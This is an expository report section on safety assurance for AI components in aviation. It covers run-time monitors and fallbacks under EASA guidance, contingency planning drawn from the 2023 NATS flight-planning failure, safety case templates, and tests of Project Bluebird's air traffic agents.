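Garmin Autoland brings an aircraft to a lasting safe state by landing it. It activates automatically or when anyone on board presses a button, then chooses an airport and communicates with air traffic control. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that regulators first certified it in May 2020 and that more than 15 aircraft models now offer it. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the FAA and EASA had both approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop. Regulators are thus willing to approve a machine that lands an aircraft when no pilot can take over.

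Autoland's operational record is perfect but extremely short. Daleo counts one real activation, which ended in a safe landing. The calculation used for trials with controllers gives

(1 − p)¹ = 0.05, so p = 0.95.

At 95% confidence, a single success is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 95%. Nobody expects the system to be that bad, but that confidence comes from its design, analysis and testing, not from the one success. If the count of one includes needless activations, then these are probably rare, given the size of the fleet, which is useful but separate evidence.

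A manufacturer could not simply reuse Autoland's approval for an aircraft flown by an AI component, because Autoland is a last resort for a rare emergency. An AI component that hands over control once in 10,000 hours might need the fallback much more often than a pilot would. The fallback has to be more reliable if the main controller fails more often.

### Risk mitigation and delegated oversight in Europe

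EASA's 2024 concept paper covers monitors and fallbacks under "AI safety risk mitigation". The agency expects that developers will sometimes be unable to complete learning assurance or fully explain a model's behaviour. They then have to decide whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection. The need is greater when the AI has more authority or a more critical function, and it also depends on service experience. EASA suggests monitoring the AI component's output, shutting down the AI-based system if necessary, and recovering with a conventional backup. The safety assessment must also cover this protection, and may require it to be independent of the AI component.

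The developer cannot use such protection to make up for a missing safety assessment or weak information security. This restriction is sensible because a developer who has not identified the hazards cannot know what the monitor should look for. EASA also mentions letting the user switch the AI function off. That depends on a person noticing the problem, so it adds nothing to a safety case that gives no credit for human recovery.

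In EASA's 2026 draft, Level 3 applications under delegated oversight use an independent "operational oversight system" that emulates a watchful person, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The system can take over the monitoring, but a company or a person is still accountable for what it misses.

"Emulating a watchful person" is too vague to be a requirement. A remote operator might notice that an aircraft is drifting off course, that its radio replies make no sense, or that smoke is rising near the planned landing site. A monitor that compares position with the flight plan would detect only the first. The safety case should list each failure that a person would have had to catch, and show how the oversight system detects it and how long detection takes. The time budget for human recovery still applies, with the machine's detection and response times in place of the person's.

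### Does this only move the problem?

Run-time assurance could allow AI to be used in functions where it otherwise couldn't be, because the first machine learning standard stops at level C. If a failure of the whole function would be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback need level A, but existing rules may allow the AI component to be at level C. One objection is that this moves the assurance problem from the AI component to the monitor without solving it, and Fenn and colleagues give good reasons to take that objection seriously.

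To use this reduction, the developer must assure the AI component to at least level C and show that the monitor correctly detects all the component's failure conditions in all operating conditions. No failure of the AI component may disable the monitor, and the developer may use the reduction only once in the design. Fenn and colleagues think that separation could in principle protect the monitor, but doubt whether anyone can meet the other requirements for an AI component. EASA adds that developers may not lower the assurance level of items inside an AI component, so the monitor and fallback have to be outside it.

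The objection is weaker where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Choosing a good route means weighing wind, fuel, traffic and delays. Checking that the route stays 1,000 feet above the terrain takes only a map and some arithmetic, and a conventional program can do it at level A if the map and the position are trustworthy. The fallback can also be less capable than the AI component, for example by burning more fuel or leaving larger gaps between aircraft, as long as it remains safe. If the two were equally capable in every way, there would be little reason to install the AI component.

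Brat and colleagues propose supporting such a system with contracts, which state what each part will do if certain conditions hold. The monitor's contract might state that it will detect a dangerous descent and switch to the fallback within one second. The fallback's contract might state that it will recover the aircraft if it receives control with enough height remaining. Engineers can then check that the contracts are compatible. If the monitor takes two seconds, the aircraft in the earlier example needs 513 feet instead of 413, so a fallback designed for 413 feet will not save it.

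Contracts do not remove the difficulty for systems that interpret images or emulate a human overseer. To catch every missed obstacle, a monitor has to find obstacles itself, and the best way to do that may be another trained model. EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow that model at level A or B either, so it could not be the level A monitor for a catastrophic failure. The developer then needs either a conventional way to detect obstacles, such as radar, or an operation that keeps the aircraft away from them. If the aircraft has only one camera and nobody on board to look outside, checking the camera system's output will not reveal another aircraft that the system has missed.

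## Writing contingency procedures for the loss of the AI

A fallback function can keep aircraft apart for a while after an AI component fails, but people have to decide how much traffic to accept for the rest of the day and when the component is fit to use again. A contingency procedure prepares them to make these decisions. For a control centre, the hardest part is reducing traffic to a level controllers can handle before the fallback is no longer enough.

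### What the law requires

Existing law requires contingency plans whatever technology a provider uses. *Legal Aspects of Contingency*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, quotes Regulation 2017/373 as requiring a provider to have plans "for all the services it provides". Annex 11, the air traffic services standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), requires plans for any disruption or potential disruption of air traffic services and the services that support them. Covering potential disruption is important for an AI component because a provider may have good reason to distrust a model that has not yet caused any trouble.

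EASA's *Annex III to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017) says a contingency plan may define measures, coordination with other organisations and alternative services. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2020) adds that circumstances vary too much for exact, detailed procedures. But ICAO's *Material Relating to Contingency Planning* advises states to complete and agree their plans before the event as far as they can, because time is short once it happens. A provider can follow both pieces of advice by settling in advance whatever does not depend on the circumstances, such as who may switch a tool off, how many aircraft a controller may then handle and which neighbouring centres to call.

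ICAO's *Contingency Planning and Response for Air Navigation Services* classifies the failure or degradation of an air traffic system as an event that leaves the airspace safe but restricts or removes service, unlike a volcanic ash cloud, which makes the airspace itself dangerous. The provider therefore mainly has to work out how many aircraft it can still serve.

IFATCA (2025) reports that a 2024 conference in Montreal agreed that ICAO should develop new guidance with states and industry. ICAO includes the recovery phase in the scope of this guidance. EASA's 2020 guidance refers providers to Eurocontrol's (2009) guidelines.

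### The British failure of 28 August 2023

On a busy public holiday in 2023, the system that processes flight plans for British airspace stopped working, and so did its backup. The system contained no AI, but its failure is good evidence of what happens when a provider has to return to manual work. An independent panel investigated the failure for the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA).

The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The code DVL stands for two waypoints, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, it matched the code to the wrong waypoint, so the aircraft appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The system shut itself down to avoid sending corrupt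 data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination. By the rule of three, such a record shows only that fewer than one plan in 5 million stops the system. At 750 plans an hour, the system could still fail about once every nine months, so a long record of success does not remove the need for a contingency plan.

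Staff at the Swanwick control centre had seven terminals for entering flight data by hand. They could process about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers could still work because the system had stored flight data for the next four hours, but these data became less accurate as flights changed their routes, speeds and levels. NATS, which runs the service, estimates that staff can keep up with the changes for only about two hours before it has to restrict traffic.

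| Local time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop | No limit |
| 11:00 | Restrictions begin | 360 |
| 12:30 | NATS tightens the restrictions | 60 |
| 13:00 | NATS tightens them again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the restrictions | Rising |
| 18:03 | Restrictions end | No limit |

NATS received no reports of safety occurrences caused directly by the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

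Hiring more people could not easily have prevented the disruption. NATS calculated that replacing 80% of the automatic capacity during the busiest seven months of the year would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million annually. It also expected more manual entry to produce more errors. The panel accepted that a full manual backup was not justified but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements. It also concluded that the system should have been able to set aside a troublesome flight plan and continue working.

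Tests in June 2024 showed that the 2018 version of the software would have sent this flight plan to a person and continued with the others. The supplier left out the check that did this when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had not known that the check existed. A contingency plan can become out of date when a supplier changes a system, even if the provider's own procedures stay the same.

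### What an AI component changes

The British controllers had hours of stored data and continued to separate aircraft as usual. If an AI component that helps separate aircraft fails, the provider may have only minutes to respond.

It is also harder to judge whether a model can be trusted. A flight planning system that has shut down is obviously unavailable, but a model may remain reliable in clear weather after it has become unreliable near thunderstorms. The provider could switch the model off completely, but controllers would then lose its help in clear weather. If controllers keep using it there, they need a precise rule for what counts as "near thunderstorms".

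A provider also has to notice that the model has become less reliable before it can start a contingency procedure. SafeTeam, a European research project, developed a digital assistant for en route controllers. The regulators' review in SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) found that the assistant had no way to monitor drift and did not appear to show how uncertain its forecasts were. The assistant was still a prototype that only gave advice, so its developers could correct these problems.

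One faulty model can also affect many places at once. If ten control centres use the same model and one discovers a dangerous error, the other nine have the same error, whether or not they have seen it. In most local failures, a centre can ask its neighbours for help, but here the neighbours may have to withdraw the tool at the same time.

Finally, the manual capacity in the plan may be out of date if controllers' skills have faded since the tool arrived.

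### Degraded modes and triggers

A degraded mode is a planned way of working without the full system. The provider should define each mode by what still works, who or what keeps the aircraft apart, and how much traffic the mode can support. The table gives an example for a sector in which an AI component helps one controller separate up to 30 aircraft (all numbers are illustrative).

| Mode | What is available | Who keeps aircraft apart | Traffic limit |
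|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | AI component, fallback, radar and radio | Controller with the AI component | 30 |
| Restricted | The same, but no use of the AI component near thunderstorms | Controller, alone near thunderstorms | 20 |
| Fallback | Conventional program, radar and radio | Controller with the program, using wider spacing | No new aircraft until 15 remain |
| Manual | Radar and radio | Controller alone | 15 |
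| Emergency | No reliable picture, or more traffic than the controller can handle | Neighbouring sectors and pilots, following agreed instructions | No new aircraft |

The emergency mode is necessary because the other modes may not be possible. SKYbrary's *Safety Management for Contingency* notes that a unit may fail to meet the minimum conditions for continuing its service and have to switch to another mode. In the example, a controller who suddenly has 30 aircraft and no fallback is in the emergency mode, even if the plan calls it manual mode.

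Each change of mode needs a trigger that people or equipment can observe, such as an alarm from the run-time monitor, a warning from the developer, weather outside the operational design domain, or a set number of missed conflicts. "Loss of confidence in the model" is too vague to use as a trigger.

That number should depend on how often misses occur when nothing has changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool normally misses one conflict in 10,000, that a sector has 200 conflicts a day and that a centre has 50 sectors. The centre will then see about one miss a day, so if it withdrew the tool after every miss, it would do so almost daily. If misses are independent, two in the same sector on the same day would happen by chance only about once every 100 days across the centre. Two such misses are therefore a reasonable trigger for withdrawal, and one miss for an investigation. A single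 miss that nearly caused a collision should still be enough to withdraw the tool.

The procedure should let the shift supervisor withdraw the tool without asking anyone. During the 2023 incident, NATS made decisions jointly, and no single person was accountable for managing the whole incident. Engineers followed their escalation procedure and did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. For an AI component, the procedure should set a deadline for calling the developer, since the provider's engineers may be unable to tell why a model went wrong.

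### How long a sector takes to empty

In the example, each of the 30 aircraft stays in the sector for 30 minutes. If arrivals are evenly spaced, the rate at which aircraft enter and leave is

30 aircraft ÷ 30 minutes = 1 aircraft per minute.

Suppose that the AI component fails and entry stops at once. After t minutes, the number of aircraft left is

N(t) = 30 − t,

so the sector needs 15 minutes to fall to the 15 aircraft that the controller can handle alone. The fallback must keep working for at least that long. Less favourable assumptions give longer times.

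| Situation | Minutes until the controller can manage alone |
|---|---|
| Entry stops at once | 15 |
| Entry stops at once, but the controller is out of practice and can handle only 10 aircraft | 20 |
| Entry stops at once, but 20 of the 30 aircraft arrived in the last 10 minutes | 22.5 |
| Entry stops after 10 minutes | 25 |
| Entry falls by half and does not stop | 30 |

These situations can also occur together. If entry stops after 10 minutes and the controller can handle only 10 aircraft, the fallback has to last 30 minutes.

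Stopping entry quickly depends on the neighbouring sectors. In 2023, NATS first formally contacted Eurocontrol's network managers about restrictions at 10:43, and the restrictions took effect at 11:00. They delayed departures, so they did not affect aircraft already in the air. Controllers with only 15 minutes have to ask the neighbouring sectors directly to stop sending traffic. EASA's guidance on a complete failure of ground radio is a useful model. Under it, the controller immediately tells adjacent units about the failure, describes the traffic to them, and instructs them to hold or re-route flights outside the affected area. In the example, the neighbours would have to find room for 15 aircraft in 15 minutes, and they should agree to this before the tool enters service.

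The provider also has to limit how fast it lets traffic back in. If it admits one aircraft every minute once the sector is down to 15, the number stays at 15 at first, because one still leaves every minute. But 30 minutes after the failure, all the aircraft that were in the sector when it happened will have left. No aircraft leave for the next 15 minutes, because none entered during the first 15 minutes after the failure, so the sector fills up to 30 again. Admitting one aircraft every two minutes keeps the number at or below 15.

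A provider that finds 15 minutes too long can open a second sector with a standby controller, or accept less traffic in normal operation. If the limit were 22 aircraft instead of 30, the sector would fall to 15 aircraft in about nine and a half minutes. EASA's *Draft AMC and GM to Reg. (EU) 2017/373* lists factors that a provider should consider when it limits how many aircraft receive a radar-based service at once. They include controllers' workload and the reliability of the main and backup systems for communication, navigation and surveillance. A conflict detection tool is not strictly on that list, but the same reasoning applies to any tool that allows a higher limit.

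The provider could also rely on a conflict-free plan, in which the clearances that pilots already have will keep all aircraft apart for a known time. The plan has to last longer than the sector takes to empty. For illustration, if the system updates the plan every 2 minutes and the failure takes 3 minutes to detect, the last good plan may already be 5 minutes old, so it must cover at least 20 minutes to leave 15 for emptying the sector. If the AI component wrote the plan, a conventional program should check it before anyone depends on it. A controller still has to watch the traffic, because the plan stops being conflict-free if one pilot turns to avoid a storm.

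All these calculations assume that other sectors can accept the aircraft leaving this one. If every centre in a region withdraws the same model at once, sectors can't rely on passing their surplus to their neighbours, and the number of aircraft in the region falls only as they land or fly out. If aircraft spend an average of two hours in the region, again with evenly spaced arrivals and similar flight times, halving the traffic would take an hour even if no more aircraft took off or entered. Unless the error is immediately dangerous, it is safer for the centres to reduce traffic first and then withdraw the model one centre at a time.

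### Handing over, running on and restoring

When the AI component stops, the controller needs a picture of the traffic that does not depend on it. EASA's guidance calls for "a complete representation of the current air traffic situation", presented so that controllers are unlikely to misread it. The picture should also show what the component was doing when it failed. For example, the component may have recommended that one aircraft climb to make room for another to descend. If only the first pilot has received the instruction, the controller must be able to see this at once.

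For the period of reduced capacity, ICAO suggests a simpler set of routes, fixed levels that keep streams of traffic apart, larger gaps between aircraft at the same level, and controlled access to the area. These measures simplify the traffic as well as reducing the number of aircraft, which helps because 15 aircraft on crossing routes can be harder to manage than 20 in orderly streams. IFATCA says that if a provider has let its controllers' manual skills deteriorate by not training them, it should lower both the volume and the complexity of traffic to match the skills that remain when the system fails.

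Restoring an AI component should require more checks than withdrawing it. In 2023, each time engineers reconnected the flight planning system, the message queue sent it the same flight plan and the system shut down again. Restarting a locked model won't fix an error either, because the model will repeat it under the same conditions.

The provider should therefore find out which inputs caused the error, then either correct the model or keep those inputs away from it. NATS did the latter by installing filters to block similar flight plans. The AI component can then run alongside the controllers without influencing them, although a short trial proves little. If it handles 200 conflicts correctly in a day, by the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The trial can confirm that a known fault is gone, but the provider still needs to explain what caused it.

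Traffic should return in steps, starting with one sector. The provider also has to tell airlines and neighbouring centres when normal service will resume, so that they do not all send their delayed flights at once.

### Lost-link procedures for remotely piloted aircraft

Operators of remotely piloted aircraft plan for a similar loss. An aircraft can't receive commands once its data link fails, so the operator loads a lost-link plan before the flight. Typically, the aircraft keeps to its cleared route for a set time while it tries to reconnect, then flies to a known point to wait or land. Controllers need to know the plan in advance so they can move other traffic out of the way.

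Suppose a drone flying at 120 knots loses its link. Its contingency plan has it continue for 3 minutes and then fly 20 nautical miles to a holding area (illustrative numbers). It will cover 6 nautical miles before it turns and reach the holding area 13 minutes after the failure. Controllers can clear that path without communicating with the drone or its operator.

A control centre can also have a plan that everyone knows before a sector loses its AI component, but that plan has to work for every aircraft in the sector at once. When a drone loses its link, the other aircraft can still respond to controllers. With 30 aircraft, there are 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs to keep apart, compared with 29 pairs for one drone among 29 other aircraft. However, the crewed aircraft still have pilots and radios, so the controller can change the plan if something unexpected happens.

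If an aircraft normally uses an onboard AI component to detect other traffic, its lost-link plan should specify how it will avoid that traffic when both the link and the AI component have failed. A conventional autopilot may be able to follow the route, but it will not detect a glider crossing its path. If one operator controls five aircraft through the same ground station, all five may start their lost-link plans at the same time, so the operator has to check that the plans do not conflict.

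### How often people should practise

IFATCA's policy of a refresher course at least once a year is a minimum set by a professional association, not a measured limit on how long manual skill lasts. A controller who handled traffic alone every day for ten years may keep the skill longer than one who trained with the tool from the start.

A provider can measure this by testing groups of controllers 1, 3, 6 and 12 months after their last manual practice, using a simulated sector that starts with 30 aircraft. Suppose that every controller can handle 15 aircraft alone after 3 months, but some can handle only 12 after 6 months. The provider can then require practice every 3 months, or require it every 6 months and write a limit of 12 aircraft into the plan, in which case the sector needs 18 minutes to empty.

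Practice with the tool switched off in quiet traffic helps, but controllers who regularly handle six aircraft by hand have not shown that they can take control of 30. The first few minutes after the failure are the difficult part, and only a simulator can reproduce them safely. IFATCA thinks that refresher courses should not affect a controller's validation (permission to work a particular position). The provider can respect this by using group results for the safety case and giving extra practice to anyone who needs it.

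Organisations have to practise too. NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports more than three hours after the 2023 failure, and the telephone system could not cope with the demand. The panel thought realistic testing would have exposed this weakness, and it recommended regular rehearsals of major incidents across the industry. A report on a large NATS failure in 2014 had already criticised the lack of planning and coordination for such events.

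A rehearsal should use the staff who would be on duty in a real failure. On the day of the failure, the engineer with detailed knowledge of the system was on call at home because of the public holiday, and took an hour and a half to reach the site. A rehearsal on an ordinary weekday, with every specialist in the building, would not have revealed that delay.

To support a safety case, the provider needs results from drills that begin without warning and at the highest permitted traffic level. It should record how long it took to stop aircraft entering the sector, the largest number of aircraft in the sector, every conflict the controller missed, and how long the fallback was needed. If the fallback can last 20 minutes but the longest drill needed it for 24, the procedure has failed, even if no simulated aircraft came too close to each other.

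## Putting the argument together for an aircraft and for air traffic control

Drill results, test scores and failure limits each support a different claim, and a safety case has to connect them.

In the braking system for taxiing aircraft, for example, the limits of one missed sign in 5,000 and one missed image in ten are strict enough only because pilots also look for No Entry signs themselves. If pilots came to rely on the alert and stopped looking, both limits would be too loose, even though the test results would be the same.

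### Templates for the argument

A template is an outline of claims that a team fills in for its own system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), combines standard argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence. It covers only the learned component. Its top claim is that, in a defined environment, the model meets the safety requirements allocated to it. The table applies AMLAS's six stages to the sign detector.

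| Stage | What the developer has to justify | Example for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model | Miss no more than one sign in 5,000 |
| Requirements | How these become measurable requirements for the model | Miss no more than one image in ten |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Enough signs in low sun, with checked labels |
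| Learning | The choice of model and training method | Why this network and this measure of error |
| Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data not used in training | Separate results for each kind of light |
| Deployment | That the model still meets them inside the real system | Tests with the aircraft's own camera and computer |

AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, so it cannot show that one sign in 5,000 is the right limit. It also requires a lot of paperwork, even for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, counts 34 items of evidence in the AMLAS process.

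AMLAS needs some changes for reinforcement learning, because the model's actions determine which situations it encounters in training. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out that the reward function, which the developer writes in the learning stage, therefore affects the training data, which was supposed to be fixed in the previous stage.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of developers changing a model's training to address a hazard. The model recommended doses for patients with sepsis of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden large changes of dose can harm these patients, and the model recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers added a penalty for large changes, gave the model information about the change in dose, and retrained it, which reduced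 the share to 8%. Penalising an air traffic agent for letting aircraft get too close can likewise make this behaviour rarer without ruling it out.

The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") template covers the whole system and its effects on society. Its top level is an ethical argument about who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people keep proper control. The next level is a system argument that the system is safe throughout its life, both within and outside its operating context. Hazards, monitors and human oversight belong at this level. AMLAS fits underneath as the argument for a model with one specific purpose, but a general-purpose model such as a large language model needs a separate argument.

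Considering the ethical level can reveal problems that are missing from a safety calculation. If a sequencing tool reduces the total number of dangerous sequences but all the new ones it creates involve small aircraft, the provider has to justify exposing their occupants to that risk. Habli and colleagues also connect respect for human autonomy with safety, because oversight offers little protection if staff do not feel free to disagree with the machine.

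The FAA and NASA are considering a set of Overarching Properties as the basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. Where DO-178C lists objectives for the development process, this approach states three things that must be true of the finished product:

- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
- Correctness: the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
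- Innocuity: anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

For the network that estimates stopping distance, intent includes the requirement that its estimate never be shorter than the reference calculation's. Correctness means that the network meets this requirement on every kind of runway it may encounter. Innocuity is harder to show, because nobody can identify which of the network's weights serve no requirement.

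A team can use these templates together, with BIG for the whole system, AMLAS for the evidence about the model, and the Overarching Properties to present the result to the American regulator. None of them determines how much evidence is enough. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted safety cases because the method seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

### The runway alignment system

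In July 2026 the FAA published a worked example at the highest assurance level, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), most of them from GE Aerospace, applied the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line between touchdown and stopping. One possible use is landing an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated, as those of Helios Airways Flight 522 were in 2005. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report is not FAA policy.

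The aircraft has cameras on its nose and on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. The filter rejects images that are too unlike the training data. The network uses each remaining image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the runway. The flight management system compares the results from the three units and calculates a correction, and the autopilot steers.

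Paul and colleagues trace the hazards down through the design:

| Part of the design | Failure by loss | Failure by error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole function | No steering | Wrong steering |
| The three perception units together | No correction data | Dangerously misleading correction data |
| One network | No answer, because the filter rejects unfamiliar images | Wrong answer, because noise or distortion affects the image |

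They class all these failures as catastrophic and say their list is not exhaustive. They consider a version in which a pilot can override the autopilot (EASA Level 2) and one with no human involvement (Level 3B), and assume level A for both. They therefore do not rely on the pilot to recover from a failure, which is sensible because an aircraft that veers at high speed can leave the runway within seconds.

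The hazard list also includes wrong answers to ordinary images. No network is always right, so such errors are normal for the model, but they can still send an aircraft off the runway. Treating them as a failure condition means the designer must deal with them somewhere in the system.

### The aircraft argument, claim by claim

The claim of intent depends on requirements that are correct, complete and verifiable, and on development data that match the foreseeable operating conditions. Paul and colleagues give only sample requirements, which would not yet support the claim. The main one is that each perception unit must calculate the angle between the aircraft and the runway during approach and landing. It sets no limit on the error and does not mention the distance from the centre line, although an aircraft can be parallel to the runway and still be partly off it.

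To support correctness, the developer has to show that the training was sound, then test both the trained model and the version on the aircraft's computer. The people who develop the component and the people who qualify it use different data, so that neither group can tailor its work to the other's data. Every image must go through the same processing in training, testing and flight.

The networks came from earlier research and were trained on simulated pictures of a Cessna 208B on one runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. To keep the networks small, the original developers cropped each picture, converted it to greyscale and divided it into 128 boxes. They reduced each box to the average of its 16 brightest pixels. This probably works well for white markings on dark asphalt, but may work badly in snow.

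The network trained on all conditions used 179,327 images for training and 26,396 for testing. Its error score at night was 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. Networks trained on only one of the daylight conditions scored 69 to 103 at night, and a network trained only on night images scored 21.6. Training on more varied data therefore reduced the error at night, but it was still higher than in the other conditions.

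These scores combine squared errors in distance and angle, so they do not give a failure rate, such as how often the aircraft would be dangerously far from the centre line. All the images came from a camera on the right wing. The report gives no results for the nose and left-wing cameras, which see the runway from different positions.

For innocuity, Paul and colleagues replace the search for unneeded parts with a condition that engineers can check. The safety assessment must identify every failure condition of the component, and a requirement on the component or on the equipment that uses its output must mitigate each one. They concede that nobody can prove that the list of failure conditions is complete for a real-world system.

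One mitigation reduces errors from distorted images by requiring the training data to include all known natural variations that could affect the output. A wrong answer to an ordinary image is harder to deal with because a single perception unit has nothing to compare it with, so the design has three units. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

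Three units protect the aircraft only if they make different mistakes. All three look at the same dark or wet runway, and if two give the same wrong answer, the condition for an announcement is never met. Ten cycles is also not a length of time. Suppose that the aircraft moves at 50 metres per second and points 2 degrees away from the centre line (illustrative numbers). It drifts sideways at

50 × sin 2° ≈ 1.7 metres per second.

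If the system runs ten cycles a second, the aircraft drifts 1.7 metres before the announcement. At one cycle a second, it drifts 17 metres, which would bring it close to the edge of a runway 45 metres wide. The requirement needs a limit in seconds, based on the width of the runway.

This is a useful outline for an argument at level A, but most of its premises still lack evidence. Paul and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to define an unfamiliar image, how to assign a failure probability to a network as one would to a sensor, and how to detect the network's failures in operation. An applicant would need to solve all of these before claiming that a catastrophic failure is rare enough.

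### The London agent

The air traffic example comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its reinforcement learning agent recommends instructions for aircraft in the en route airspace around London. For example, it may recommend a turn or a change of level to keep two aircraft apart or return one to its route. In the proposed trial, a controller decides whether to accept the recommendation and speaks to the pilot.

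In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network can turn an aircraft only 10 degrees at a time, which makes training easier. Additional software then combines repeated turns, so seven instructions to turn right by 10 degrees become one to turn right by 70 degrees.

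The agent learns by trying to avoid penalties. The main safety penalty for two aircraft is

2 × (1 − d/150) × e^(−(s/5)²),

where d is their present distance and s is the smallest distance that the simulator predicts between them, both in nautical miles. The penalty applies when d is less than 150. If the aircraft are 30 miles apart and will pass within 4 miles, below the required 5, the agent loses about 0.84 points at each step. Another penalty keeps aircraft near their routes, and costs about 0.94 points when an aircraft is 10 miles from the centre line, at the edge of its airway.

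With these weights, a predicted loss of separation can carry a smaller penalty at a single step than being far off course. The agent may still avoid the loss of separation, because its training takes later steps into account and the safety penalty grows as the aircraft approach each other. But a reviewer should ask why the developer chose these weights, since they partly determine how the agent balances the two dangers.

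Carvell and colleagues tested the agent in 100 half-hour runs, each with two aircraft at the same level in an artificial sector. The aircraft lost separation in one run, compared with nine for a version that could choose from many more turns. At 95% confidence, the agent's true failure rate could be as high as 4.7% of runs. The agent gave an average of 81 instructions per run. At the same rate per aircraft, it would give an instruction every three seconds in a sector with 15 aircraft. The researchers tested climbs and descents separately, with only one aircraft, so these tests do not show that the agent can do the whole job.

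### Testing an agent like a trainee

NATS teaches new en route controllers the fundamentals in a five-month course with about 30 simulator exercises. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the course for machines in a framework called Machine Basic Training. It assesses safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but not radio communication or human factors, such as how a student responds to mistakes.

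Each agent controls traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. Instructors grade every exercise on a four-point scale and write down their reasons. A certified assessor then uses all the reports to decide whether each skill is satisfactory. The agent passes only if every skill is satisfactory.

The published results cover the Bluebird agents Hawk and Falcon, but not the one that uses reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules drawn from controller interviews and training material, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet set constraints.

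| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The assessors failed both agents even though neither lost separation by letting aircraft come too close. Controllers must also ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards another's level, and the controller plans to stop the climb in two minutes. If the radio fails before then, the aircraft may collide. A safer method is to clear the first aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. The assessors found six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, and counting only losses of separation would have missed all of them.

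The grades seem reasonably consistent. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was as high for agents as for human trainees. The main limitation is how little traffic the agents face. The three exercises last 90 minutes in total, which is enough to find poor technique but far too little to show that dangerous errors are rare.

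### Is the simulator accurate enough?

All these tests took place in BluebirdDT, Project Bluebird's digital twin of the airspace. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), qualified controllers can watch an agent there, step in and replay what happened. But good performance in the twin is useful evidence only if real aircraft behave much like the simulated ones.

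*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, from January 2026, sets out an argument that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. It has 11 main claims in four groups:

| Part of the argument | What has to be shown | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The stored data match the real world | Radar tracks have no large gaps |
| Virtual airspace | Replayed flights match the stored data | Aircraft appear in the right places |
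| Prediction | Predicted flights match the replayed ones | Simulated descents vary as much as real ones |
| Agents | The twin exchanges data with agents correctly and allows fair assessment | Instructions arrive complete and on time |

Each group depends on the one before it. A prediction that matches the replayed flights means little if the stored positions of those flights are wrong.

For the training exercises, Carvell and colleagues compared the twin with the college's own simulator. The average horizontal error was less than 0.3 nautical miles. In each exercise, fewer than 8% of aircraft exceeded the limits of 2.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically, and the researchers checked these cases by hand to make sure that no conflict had appeared or disappeared. This shows that the twin can reproduce the college's exercises, but not how closely it matches real traffic.

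For real flights, the framework compares the distribution of predicted descents with that of recorded ones. For the Boeing 737-800, the two sets of descent times differ by about 32 seconds on a measure of how far one distribution must shift to match the other. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute covers more than 1,000 feet in that time, which is the whole vertical separation. The 32 seconds is a difference between groups of flights, not the error for a single aircraft. The framework sets no limit on an acceptable difference, so nobody can yet say whether 32 seconds is good enough.

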